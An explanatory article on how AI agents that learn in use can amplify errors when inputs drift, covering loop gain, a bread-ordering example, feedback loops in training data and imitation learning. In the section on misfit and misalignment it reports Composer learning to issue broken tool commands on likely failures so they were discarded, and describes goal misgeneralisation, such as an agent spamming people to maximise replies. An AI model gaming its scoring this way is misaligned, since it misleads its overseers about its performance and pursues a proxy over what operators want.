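# How AI agents that learn from their environment can amplify small errors when their inputs drift

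## Agents that learn in use and inputs that drift

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions over many steps, using the results of earlier actions to decide what to do next. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more of it, including commands that other software can carry out. Some agents continue to learn after release, so earlier tasks change how they handle later ones. This is useful because a system that cannot learn goes out of date as the world changes. But when the data reaching an agent no longer match what its builders prepared it for, a small mistake can affect its next action, and that action can affect the data it receives afterwards. The agent can then learn from data that its own mistake helped to produce. Whether the mistake levels off or grows depends on the loop gain, which is how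 much of the mistake returns in each cycle.

### Once round the loop

A person using a chatbot reads its answer and decides what to do with it, but a person using an agent hands over the whole job. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, draws this distinction, describing how people delegate tasks of many steps to a system that can use other software, inspect files, run commands and create or change documents by itself. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) of how such systems fail, adds to its definition that the agent acts far more often than a person checks on it, a condition that matters a good deal for errors.

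Suppose a user asks an AI office assistant for a workbook showing how many customers a company keeps from quarter to quarter. The input is the request and the company's files. The model chooses a step, such as opening a spreadsheet, and writes a command for it. Ordinary software carries out the command, which is the action. The software returns the result as text, such as a table of figures or an error message, and this becomes part of the input for the next decision. The process repeats until the workbook is finished. The user then judges the workbook, and the agent changes something about itself based on that judgement. This update distinguishes an agent that learns in use from one that only works in steps.

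So a short loop runs inside each task and a long one runs from task to task. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, who built a collection of 4,200 office and research tasks much like this one, write the long loop as

(θₜ, Mₜ) = U(θₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ)

Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and M is whatever the agent keeps outside the model, such as notes. H is the record of all tasks so far, including what the agent did and what users thought of it, and U is the rule for learning. After task t, the agent replaces its old state with a new one, which it uses for task t + 1. The formula therefore allows, but does not require, an error in H to pass into θ or M and from there into the next entry in H.

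An agent that learns in use has little evidence for each update. Before release, developers can have a model attempt the same task repeatedly and score every attempt. In use, as Tan and colleagues stress, a person may react to one result and move on, so the agent never finds out how a different attempt would have fared. In their method, the agent retries the task later on a saved copy and grades the retries itself, guided by the user's single reaction. This improved both of the small models they tested, but the reactions came from a simulated user with a marking scheme, and most real users react less systematically.

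### Where the learning is kept

An agent can keep what it learns in its context, its stored memory, the rest of its harness or the model's weights. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as everything around the model: standing instructions, accumulated memory, libraries of skills, and the code that controls the whole system. Memory is therefore part of the harness, but it behaves differently enough from the other parts to need its own name.

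The context is the text the model receives as input during a task, including its own earlier outputs. It changes at every step, often within seconds, and normally disappears when the task ends. Until then, its contents tend to persist, so a figure the agent misread in the third step may still be there in the thirtieth.

Stored memory, such as notes, past cases or a user's preferences, remains after a task ends, and the agent later brings some of it back into its context. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) describes two ways to update it. The agent can write to memory while it works, or a separate job can review recent records afterwards and extract lessons, a process the makers of the agent OpenClaw call "dreaming". Memory can also belong to one user, a team or the whole agent, which affects how widely a wrong note spreads.

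The rest of the harness usually changes between batches of tasks. GEPA, one of the methods Chen and colleagues tested, reviews the agent's attempts and then rewrites a section of its standing instructions. Another, Meta-Harness, can also edit the control code, and keeps an edit only if the agent then does better on a set of check tasks. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists tools and workflow as things an agent can revise, and these are also part of the rest of the harness. A new standing instruction applies to every later task, whereas a note stored in memory matters only when the agent retrieves it. However, people can read instructions and code. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) gives this as one reason to adapt the harness and leave the weights alone, since engineers can compare two versions line by line, while finding out why two sets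 of weights behave differently can take further experiments.

Weights are usually the slowest to change. Chen and colleagues note that retraining a large model after every session costs too much, and that training it on a handful of recent sessions tends to wear away its general abilities. But a company with enough money and users can update the weights often enough for an error to get into them within a working day. Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' responses to its coding agent Composer into a score, adjusts the weights to raise the score, tests the new version and releases it. This takes about five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. (RL is reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.) For a simpler model that completes lines of code, Cursor says it takes 1.5 to 2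 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step.

Agents in general are common by late 2026. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%. OpenAI's work agents, ChatGPT Work and Codex, had more than 35 million weekly users in September, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). These figures include agents that don't learn in use, so they are an upper bound for agents that do.

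### What drifts, and who causes it

Input drift is a change over time in the data an agent receives, or in how that data relates to the right action. Statisticians write x for the input and y for the right answer, and classify drift by which probabilities change.

Sometimes only the inputs change, which is called covariate shift. For example, an app that learned to name trees from summer photographs starts to receive pictures of bare branches in November. The correct name for any given picture is the same as before, but the app has seen few pictures like these. The distribution of inputs, P(x), has changed, while P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input, has not.

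The mix of outcomes can change instead, which is called label shift. Flu is more common in January than in July, but it causes the same symptoms all year, so P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Because P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) × P(y), a patient with a cough is more likely to have flu in January, and a doctor who still diagnosed coughs as they did in July would miss cases.

In concept drift, the relation between the input and the right answer changes for some other reason. Suppose a town lowers the speed limit on a street from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour. The road and the traffic look the same as last week, but the right speed has changed. A driver who misses the new sign has nothing else to go by, which makes concept drift the hardest kind of drift to notice from the inputs alone.

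Chen and colleagues created a drift of this last kind for language-model agents, using two sets of requests that called for the same tools. In one set, the requests lacked necessary details, and the agent was supposed to ask the user for them. In the other, the requests were complete, and needless questions counted against the agent. The agent began with 53.8% success on the incomplete requests. Fifty training tasks of that kind, with GEPA rewriting the agent's instructions, raised this by 15.5 percentage points, but fifty tasks of the other kind then lowered it by 13 points. The damage was almost entirely in one direction. After training on incomplete requests, success on complete ones was at most 1.5 points below its starting level with any of the three learning methods in the study.

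The source of a drift also matters. *Outside drift* is drift that would have happened without the agent. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in the tools that agents call, tracing 515 servers across 9,273 released versions. These servers are programs that offer tools to language models through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and retired another 22.1%. Among servers that agents reach over the internet, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

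To test the effect on agents, Liu and colleagues had a language model make similar changes to 123 servers and set twelve models the same tasks before and after. For example, a tool for finding train tickets gained a minimum-price setting. Task scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and by 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since replaced both and may cope better, but the pattern of the damage may change less than its size. New and modified tools caused most of the damage, while removing superfluous tools caused hardly any.

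*Self-caused drift* comes from the agent's own actions. A navigation app sends drivers down a quiet street, the street fills up, and the app's next traffic readings show a jam that the app caused. The same thing can happen in Composer. Nearly all the data for each new version come from users' sessions with the version before it, so a change in behaviour also changes the training data. At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Its rate of editing began to drop, and Jackson and colleagues report that it would have dropped steeply if they had not spotted the trend and changed the reward. Fewer edits must also have meant fewer examples of editing for the next version to learn from.

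### Misfit and misalignment

Drift from either source can leave an agent with a misfit, a gap between what it has learned and what its present environment requires. Misalignment is a gap between what the agent in effect pursues and what its operators want. An agent that still fills in a ticket tool's form the old way has a misfit. It is trying to get the ticket right, and an up-to-date description of the tool would probably correct its mistake. Better information does not correct misalignment, because an agent with the wrong aim will use it to pursue that aim more effectively.

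A model can become misaligned even when its inputs don't drift. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued a broken command to a tool. Because discarded examples could not count against it, the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. This flaw in the scoring caused the behavior, with no change in the users, until Jackson and colleagues began counting broken commands as failures.

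When a misfit turns into misalignment, it generally does so through a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the operators want. Syed and colleagues call the outcome goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent pursues a proxy that agreed with the real aim during training but diverges from it in use. Their invented example is an agent that sends spam to maximise "email responses". Suppose the agent at first writes only to people who have asked a company for information, so a reply is a fair sign of a useful message. Later the mailing list comes to include strangers, many of whom reply to complain. At this stage there is only a misfit, because the agent's understanding of what a reply means is out of date. But if replies still count as success and the agent still learns from them, each update favours the messages that provoke the most replies. After enough updates, the agent routinely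 provokes people, and telling it that the list has changed may no longer help.

### An agent that orders a shop's bread

A small shop sells fresh bread, and an agent does the ordering for its owner. Every evening the agent reads from the till how many loaves the shop sold. It uses recent sales to update its stored estimate of how many loaves customers will want the next day, then orders from the bakery for delivery in the morning. Unsold bread goes stale overnight, so the shop starts each day with exactly what the agent ordered. The owner wants to have a loaf for everyone who comes in for one and to throw away as little as possible.

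The agent takes recorded sales as its measure of demand, and most of the time that is reasonable. But the two are not the same:

recorded sales = the smaller of demand and stock

While there is bread on the shelf, the till records everyone who wants a loaf. After the bread sells out, customers may keep arriving, but the till can't record the loaves they would have bought.

For months demand has held at 100 loaves a day, and the agent has ordered 100. Then an office opens across the road, and demand rises to 120. This is outside drift, since the office would have opened no matter who ordered the bread. It also changes the right response to the same input. When the till recorded 100 sales, the right order used to be 100, and now it is 120. The agent has a misfit of 20 loaves, but it can detect this only through the till, which records sales and so can never show more than the number of loaves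 the agent ordered.

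## When an error is amplified and when it is only repeated

If demand stays at 120, the agent orders 100 loaves, sells 100 and orders 100 again. It orders 20 too few every day, but the error doesn't grow. Other errors do grow. They need different repairs and can look harmless for the first few rounds.

In *repetition*, the same error recurs at the same size every time the system runs, like a clock that is always five minutes slow. In *accumulation*, separate errors add up, but none makes the next one larger. A clock that loses a minute a day is an hour slow after sixty days, but it still loses only a minute on the sixtieth day. In *amplification*, an error passes back through the loop and makes later errors larger or more likely. A driver who takes a wrong turn ends up on less familiar streets, where another wrong turn is more likely.

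### The loop gain

One rule covers all of these cases:

e(t+1) = g·e(t) + d

Here e(t) is the size of the error in round t. A round is one pass through the loop, such as a step in a task, an update to the agent's notes or a retraining of the model. The fresh error, d, is the error the agent would make in a round even if everything before it had been right. The loop gain, g, is how much of one round's error carries over into the next, as a proportion of that error.

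When g is 0, nothing returns. The error is d in every round, which is repetition.

When g lies between 0 and 1, the error grows, but by less each round. It is d in the first round, d + g·d in the second and d + g·d + g²·d in the third. It levels off when the returning error plus the fresh error equals the current error, so that e = g·e + d. Solving for e gives d/(1−g). The loop therefore multiplies the fresh error by 1/(1−g), which is 2 when 50% of the error returns, 10 when 90% returns and 100 when 99% returns.

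When g = 1, all of the old error returns and each round adds another d, so the error accumulates steadily and reaches t·d after t rounds. When g is above 1, the error grows by a larger amount each round, and this runaway growth would continue even without new errors.

With a fresh error of 10 in every round, the rule gives these errors:

| Loop gain | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Round 50 |
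|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 99.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 | 500 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 21 | 33.1 | 159 | 11,639 |

After three rounds, gains of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 have produced errors of about 27, 30 and 33, and ordinary noise could easily hide the difference. By the fiftieth round, the error at a gain of 0.9 has almost stopped growing, and the error at a gain of 1.1 is more than a hundred times as large.

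The gain also determines what happens to a single error when no new errors follow. The error fades if the gain is below 1, stays the same if it is 1, and grows if it is above 1. The shop with the new office across the road has a gain of exactly 1. The office's opening was a single event that left the agent wrong by 20 loaves, and that full error has returned in the till's sales data every evening since. On a chart, this would look the same as an error that is only repeated.

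### A shop that orders less and less

A different drift makes the shop's error grow. Suppose demand was always 100 loaves a day and is now either 80 or 120 with equal chance, so the average is still 100. Once a month, the agent now sets its order to the previous month's average daily sales.

In the first month the shop stocks 100 loaves a day. The till records 80 sales on quiet days and 100 on busy days, when 120 people want a loaf. Average sales are 90, so the agent orders 90. Next month the till records 80 on quiet days and 90 on busy ones, so the order falls to 85, then to 82.5, and so on towards 80. The agent's estimate of average demand is too low by 10 loaves, then 15, then 17.5, approaching 20.

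These numbers follow the rule. If the stock is S, average sales are (80 + S)/2. The shortfall is e = 100 − S, so the new shortfall is 0.5·e + 10. The gain g is therefore 0.5, d is 10 and the limit is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. The gain is one half because the shop sells out on half of its days, and on those days recorded sales equal the amount the agent ordered.

Suppose instead that the owner buys 100 loaves every day, whatever the agent recommends. The till records 80 or 100, so the agent estimates 90 every month and its error stays at 10. The agent and its faulty measure of demand are the same as before, but its estimate no longer affects the stock, so g is 0. Many real shops are closer to this case. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) notes that retailers often choose a stock policy from old sales records and then keep it fairly stable, although the old stock levels still determine how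 much demand those records missed.

The spiralling shop ends up with excellent records, because at 80 loaves it sells out every day, throws nothing away and sells exactly what the agent forecast. But it now turns away an average of 20 customers a day, up from 10. *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes this condition in general terms, as learning that settles at a distance from the truth. It distinguishes a static bias, which doesn't depend on the learner's state, from a dynamic bias, which does. A static bias acts like d, while a dynamic bias can give the loop a gain.

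In one of their experiments with a dynamic bias, Zhang and colleagues used an image classifier's own answers to corrupt its training labels. For a random half of the examples in one class, they replaced the label with the most likely wrong answer if the classifier was right, and with the classifier's own answer if it was wrong. The classifier's error on its training labels rose briefly and then fell, as in successful training. But its accuracy on the true labels for that class ended between 23% and 50%, depending on how long the corruption lasted. Longer corruption did not always do more damage, which would fit an error that levels off, though the results also varied a good deal between runs.

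Pedregal, Trapero and Holgado (2024), in *Tobit Exponential Smoothing*, tested both versions of the shop with a standard forecasting method that gives recent sales the most weight. For the version with fixed stock, they simulated 10,000 sales histories in which demand averaged 100 and typically varied by 20 either way. The forecasts were 7.9 too low on average when stock capped sales at 100, and 13.9 too low when it capped them at 90.

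The closed-loop test used a year of real daily sales of hobby goods in Wisconsin, treated as the true demand, and each forecast set the next day's stock. The stock included a safety margin based on a service level, the chance that the goods last the day. At a service level of 99%, the standard forecasts were 9.9 units too low, compared with 9.1 for an improved method that accounts for sold-out days. At 80%, the standard forecasts were 42.3 units too low, compared with 6.6 for the improved method. At 70%, the standard forecasts followed demand for about five weeks, while there was always stock left over. Then a bad forecast caused the goods to sell out, and the standard forecasts kept falling until they were meaningless and never recovered. This pattern is expected from the bread shop example, since a lower service level means more sold-out days and so a larger gain.

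Airlines knew about this problem much earlier. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, analysed how wrong assumptions about customers can steadily reduce both an airline's high-fare sales and the number of seats it holds back for high-fare passengers. A person would usually notice this decline. Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, call their own simulated spiral unrealistic because any inventory manager would correct the forecasts by hand before things got so bad. An agent that orders stock without supervision has no one to make that correction.

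### Where the rule breaks down

The rule treats g and d as constants, but in most real systems they depend on the size of the error. The bread shop has a gain of 0.5 only while the stock is between 80 and 120. Above 120 it never sells out, and the gain is 0. Below 80 it sells out every day, and the gain is 1. As a result, the shop may not recover even after the cause of the error has gone. Suppose the order has sunk to 80 and demand then returns to a steady 100. The shop sells 80 loaves, orders 80 and stays there. If the owner had held the stock at 100, the agent's estimate would have been right again within a month.

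A runaway error can't grow forever. For example, a share of the population cannot exceed 100%, and a shop cannot order fewer than zero loaves. So a gain above 1 describes how an error starts to grow, but not where it stops.

A single g can also hide large differences within one system. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows a separate gain for every kind of input. For example, a video site might predict how long people will watch each video and feature those with the highest predictions, which itself raises their watch time. This loop might be weak for videos that people search for by name and strong for those they find only on the front page. Hardt also lets conditions change between rounds. If every gain stays below some fixed level under 1, the influence of the starting error fades even if the environment never settles, though the system may then never settle either.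 Much of the paper concerns stronger loops, where plain retraining diverges.

The gain can also be negative, which happens when an agent overcorrects. An agent that follows a shortage of 10 loaves with a surplus of 12, then a shortage of 14.4, has a gain of −1.2, and its swings will keep growing. Engineers usually call feedback that opposes an error negative and feedback that reinforces it positive, and negative feedback is generally considered better. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) recommends asking whether the loop converges to a desirable state instead of relying on these labels. That seems right, since under the rule above the error shrinks when the gain is 0.5 but grows when it is −1.2.

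### Training on labels from an earlier model

In the shop example, the error feeds back through a single number. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies a loop that runs through an entire training set. The paper starts with a program that tags photographs. Some people tag their photos by hand, and others accept the program's tags. Both kinds of photo go online, where the developer later collects training data for the next version.

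They train the first model on a set of human-labelled examples. In each round, they add m new examples with human labels and k with labels from the current model, then train a new model on all the data collected so far. The input photographs always come from the same source, so only the labels can drift.

They then follow one bias at a time, such as the share of images that a model labels as female. A training method has *consistent calibration* with error δ if the bias in a model's output differs from the bias in its training data by at most δ on average. This must hold whatever labels the data carry, because the labels change from round to round. If it does, and if δ does not increase as the data grow, the model's bias never moves further from that of the original human labels than

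(m + k)/m × δ

Suppose δ is 2 percentage points. If people supply half of the new labels, the bias can move by at most 4 points. If they supply a fifth, the limit is 10 points, and if they supply one in a hundred, it is 200 points, which is too large to limit a percentage.

The proof uses a version of the rule above. If b is the bias that has built up in the training data, and n is the number of examples after round t, then

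b(t) ≤ (1 − m/n)·b(t−1) + (k/n)·δ

The gain is 1 − m/n, which is below 1 as long as people contribute any new labels. Dividing the fresh error, (k/n)·δ, by one minus the gain, which is m/n, gives a limit of (k/m)·δ for the error in the data. The model can add another δ, for a total of (m + k)/m × δ. As the collection grows, the gain rises towards 1, but the fresh error shrinks in proportion, so the limit stays the same. With no new human labels, the gain is exactly 1 and the error is no longer guaranteed to stay bounded. Researchers have studied that case as model collapse, in which models degrade as they train on their own output.

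Whether δ is small depends partly on how a model chooses its answers. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, who can't be told apart by looking. A model that always chooses the more likely label will call all of them nurses. If human and model labels arrive in equal numbers, the share labelled as nurses in the new data is the average of 2/3 and 1, which is 5/6, and the share in the whole collection moves towards 5/6. A model that instead samples its labels, calling a random two thirds nurses, keeps the share at 2/3.

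Sampling does less damage to the data but gets fewer individual answers right, which may explain why developers don't always choose it. The model that predicts "nurse" every time is right about 67% of these women. The sampling model is right about only 56%, because it often labels nurses as doctors and doctors as nurses.

Taori and Hashimoto ran the procedure in three settings. The first used small synthetic images in ten classes, with dogs in half of the images. They began with 50,000 images and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The share of images that the model called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when 80% of the new labels came from the model, and by 0.3 points when 50% did. Accuracy improved by 1.6% and 2.4% respectively, because the collection had grown tenfold. The bias stayed well below the theoretical limit, mainly because δ fell as the data grew. When they trained each new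 model on a random sample no larger than the original collection, the bias grew more and came closer to the limit.

The results were much worse in the second setting. The models had to identify the activity in a photograph and who was doing it, and the test covered activities such as cooking in which most of the people were women. The human labels were about 70% female, but the first model predicted 90%, so δ was about 20 points and the theorem's limit soon passed 100%. After 16 rounds, the models predicted 97% female when 80% of the labels came from models, and 95% when half did. Most of the increase in bias came before any feedback, since the first model added about 20 points and the loop added only another 5 to 7. In activities where most of the people were men, the bias grew in the opposite direction.

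In the third, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completed sentences for 13 rounds, with 80% of each round's new text coming from the model. Taori and Hashimoto compared nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random from the more likely ones, with beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence overall. They counted quotation marks as a crude sign of repetitive text. The average per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search result exceeded the predicted limit, which relied on an estimate of δ from the first model alone. Later models were not guaranteed to be as well calibrated.

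They also tracked toxic text. About 23% of the human-written completions were toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's. As the loop ran, the model's figure stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. A loop can therefore amplify a departure from the data even when most people would call the change good.

Taori and Hashimoto tried to stabilise beam search by deliberately training the model for too long, so that its output would resemble its training data more closely. The final count of quotation marks dropped from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model became far worse at predicting new text, and a quarter of its five-word sequences were copied from the training data. The result supports their explanation, but the method is hard to recommend as a remedy.

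### Cutting the loop

An ordinary test on a fixed set of questions measures only the new errors an agent makes, not how much those errors affect later steps. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) makes this point about robots that learn by imitating recorded actions. A simple controller turns each action the robot chooses into movement, and its settings determine how much a wrong choice disturbs what follows. Two robots can therefore score about the same on recorded data even though one's worst runs go much worse than the other's.

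To find out whether a loop amplifies errors, a tester can run the agent twice on the same tasks, once normally and once with the loop cut. To cut the loop, the tester replaces the agent's own outputs with correct ones before each new round. In a single task, the tester corrects the earlier text in the agent's context. For an agent with stored memory, the tester corrects the notes, as in a later experiment on memory. In retraining, the tester uses human labels. If the agent's errors are larger in the normal run, the loop amplifies them. If they are the same size in both runs, they only repeat or add up.

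In the bread shop, the correct output is an order of 100 loaves, so cutting the loop means holding the stock at 100. The error is then 10 instead of 20. The loop therefore doubles the error, which matches the factor 1/(1−g) for a gain g of 0.5.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for text generation in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They gave GPT-2 the openings of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue each one. They measured its error in predicting the next word, both after its own text and after the real text. If errors only added up, the total over a passage would equal the average error on real text multiplied by the number of words. The actual total was 61% higher when GPT-2 always chose the likeliest next word, 70% higher with beam search and 39% higher with random sampling. Arora and colleagues call this "accumulation", but under the definitions used here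 it is amplification, because accumulation alone would give an excess of zero. They took the correct probabilities from a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia, so the percentages depend on how accurate that copy is. Random sampling was the most stable method, as Taori and Hashimoto also found.

The two runs being compared must cover the same number of steps. In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026), a model predicts the course of a simulated nuclear accident step by step. Its error was 8.7 times as large when it worked from its own predictions as when it received the correct previous state. But that figure compares error over a whole sequence with error on single steps, so some of the ratio is ordinary accumulation of error, as the paper acknowledges.

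In some loops, the error soon stops growing. In *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026), a model of a power grid that ran on its own predictions overcounted by 1.6% at the first step, 2.4% at the second, 3.2% at the fifth and 3.3% at the tenth. The error doubled before it levelled off, although the paper concludes that it does not compound. A gain of 0.5, with each step adding a 1.6% error and carrying over half of the previous step's error, would produce almost the same numbers (1.6, 2.4, 3.1 and 3.2). The overcount did no harm in this case because it affected all the options under comparison equally.

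Correct outputs are often hard or impossible to get. The bread shop would need someone to stand at the door and count the people who left without a loaf. For systems that follow the linear rule, Hardt offers an easier method: divide one change by the change before it. The shop's order fell by 10 loaves and then by 5, a ratio of 0.5, so the owner could have worked out after two updates that it would settle at 80. But this works only if outside conditions stay constant. If demand itself changes between updates, the ratio reflects both that change and the effect of the loop. Cutting the loop is the more reliable test when inputs are drifting.

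### One mistake in many copies

An error can do great harm without being amplified if many agents repeat it. Suppose 10,000 shops use the same ordering agent to estimate demand, and every owner holds the stock at the old level of 100 loaves. Each agent's estimate is wrong by the same 10 loaves every month, without growing worse. Each shop turns away an average of 10 customers a day, compared with 20 at the single shop where the amplified error reduced the order to 80 loaves, but together the 10,000 shops turn away 100,000 customers a day.

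Copies of one agent produce a larger combined error than the same number of separate decision-makers. If 10,000 shopkeepers each misjudged demand by 10 loaves, independently and as often too high as too low, most of their errors would cancel. Their combined error would typically be about 1,000 loaves, because the total of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. If 10,000 copies of one agent were each off by 10 loaves, they would all err in the same direction, and their combined error would be 100,000 loaves.

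On the other hand, a repeated mistake is easier to repair. One correction to the shared software fixes all 10,000 estimates in the next round, whereas a shop whose error has been amplified can keep making it after the original cause has gone. This advantage lasts only while the copies remain separate. If the shops pooled their sales records to train the next version of the agent, and that version set their orders, a sold-out shelf in one shop would lower the orders of all the others.

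## How one mistake leads to others within a single task

A long task can fail even if a mistake at one step doesn't make mistakes at later steps more likely. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, no matter what happened before, and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. This isn't amplification, because the hundredth step is no more likely to go wrong than the first.

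Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same calculation to work out how long a task an agent can complete. If p is the chance of getting one step right and s is the chance of completing the whole task, the number of steps is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row without a mistake. At 99.9%, that number rises to 693, so a small improvement in accuracy per step lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long.

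The formula assumes that the error rate never changes and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Agents that repair their mistakes last longer than it predicts, but agents fail sooner when one mistake makes the next more likely. Robotics researchers studied this second problem well before anyone built agents from language models.

### Leaving the expert's path

In imitation learning, a system learns from recordings of an expert. A model that learns to drive from a careful driver's recordings is trained mostly on images from the middle of the lane. If the model then steers slightly wrong, the car moves towards the verge. The driver never went there, so no recording shows how to steer back, and the model's next action is little better than a guess. This is called self-caused drift because the car's own mistake has changed its camera images, even though the road is the same.

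Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the learner's average chance of choosing a wrong action in the situations the expert gets into. Over T steps, the chance of at least one wrong action is at most ε × T. After a wrong action, the learner may be somewhere the expert never went. Nothing limits its error rate there, so it could get every remaining step wrong, making up to T mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

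εT × T = εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner has up to a 10% chance of leaving the expert's path, after which it can make up to 100 mistakes. It therefore makes up to 10 mistakes per task on average. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the average would be εT, or 0.1.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that some tasks are this bad. For example, a learner on a 100-step route might take the wrong exit at the first step in 10% of its runs and be unable to turn back. If it would handle the other 99 steps perfectly on the right road, its average error on the expert's route is only 0.1% per step, but in one run out of ten it spends the rest of the journey in the wrong place.

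Most mistakes are easier to undo. Suppose a lamp should stay on, and at each step a faulty controller has a 0.1% chance of flipping the switch. One mistake leaves the lamp off until another mistake turns it back on. If w(t) is the chance that the lamp is wrongly off after step t, then

w(t+1) = (1 − 2ε)·w(t) + ε

This is the loop-gain rule with a gain of 0.998 and a fresh error of 0.001. Over 100 steps the lamp is off for an average of 4.7 steps, which is about half the worst case but 47 times what it would be if mistakes had no effect on later steps. The formula for this total matches one that Ross and colleagues quote from earlier work on predicting sequences. The chance of the lamp being off eventually levels out at 50%, but this takes more than a thousand steps, so over a short task the error appears to grow without limit.

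### Recording the way back

The damage from a wrong action depends on how easily it can be corrected. Ross and colleagues measure this with u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The value of u is small if the expert can steer the car back to the middle of the lane within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if the car is already in a ditch.

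If the learner has an error rate of ε in the situations it gets itself into, and not just in the expert's, the extra cost is at most u × ε × T. This follows from comparing a run in which the expert controls every step with runs in which the learner controls the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each step handed to the learner adds at most u times its chance of error at that step, and there are T steps. If u is 3, the learner in the earlier example has an expected extra cost of at most 0.3, compared with a worst case of 10.

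Ordinary recordings don't produce a low error rate in the learner's own situations, because they don't contain those situations. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a method that adds them:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first model learns from the recordings.
2. The model performs the task, and the expert marks what the right action would have been in each situation it reached.
3. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and the next model learns from the whole collection.
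4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the developer keeps the model that does best on a separate check.

The model's mistakes now determine which situations enter the training data, but the expert still supplies the right answers. When the car strays towards the verge, the expert marks "steer left", and the next model has an example of how to return. Ross and colleagues prove that cost then grows in proportion to T as long as u stays small. The number of training rounds needed also grows roughly in proportion to T. In a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods, including one from Ross and Bagnell's paper that gradually hands control from the expert to the learner.

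The method needs an expert who can judge hundreds of awkward situations, which may be expensive or dangerous to produce. It also doesn't help with mistakes that even the expert couldn't undo. If u is as large as T, the bound is εT² again.

### When a longer task is no harder

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the choice of training score can remove much of the εT² penalty for learning from recordings alone. For years, that penalty had suggested that this kind of learning was a poor choice for long tasks. The paper studied log loss, which penalises a model more when it gave less probability to the action the expert took. Developers already use log loss to train language models to predict text.

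The older argument bounds the chance of an error anywhere in a run by multiplying the average error per step by T, the number of steps. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. Log loss adds up over the steps of a run, so training with it amounts to fitting the probability of the whole run. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, both have been in the same situations. The chance that a run contains a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so the bound needs no extra term for moving from the expert's situations to the learner's.

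For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded runs, |Π| is the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) that the learner selects from, and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. The formula doesn't include the task's length, T, so if a task gives a fixed reward at the end, a longer version is no harder to learn. If each step can earn or lose a point, R equals T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T². For example, if 0.1% of runs contain any disagreement, a run of 100 steps loses at most 0.1 points on average.

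Foster and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider. As the task got longer, the learner did no worse relative to the expert, and in BeamRider it did slightly better. Results for text generation were mostly similar but less clear.

This result is consistent with the earlier one because it requires stronger conditions. One of the candidate policies must match the expert exactly, and the same parameters must be used at every step, as they are in a language model. If each step has its own parameters, a longer task gives the learner more to learn, and the quadratic penalty can return. An expert who varies between good actions is also harder to copy. In the worst case, when each step can earn a point, the number of recordings needed to copy such an expert grows with the square of the task's length.

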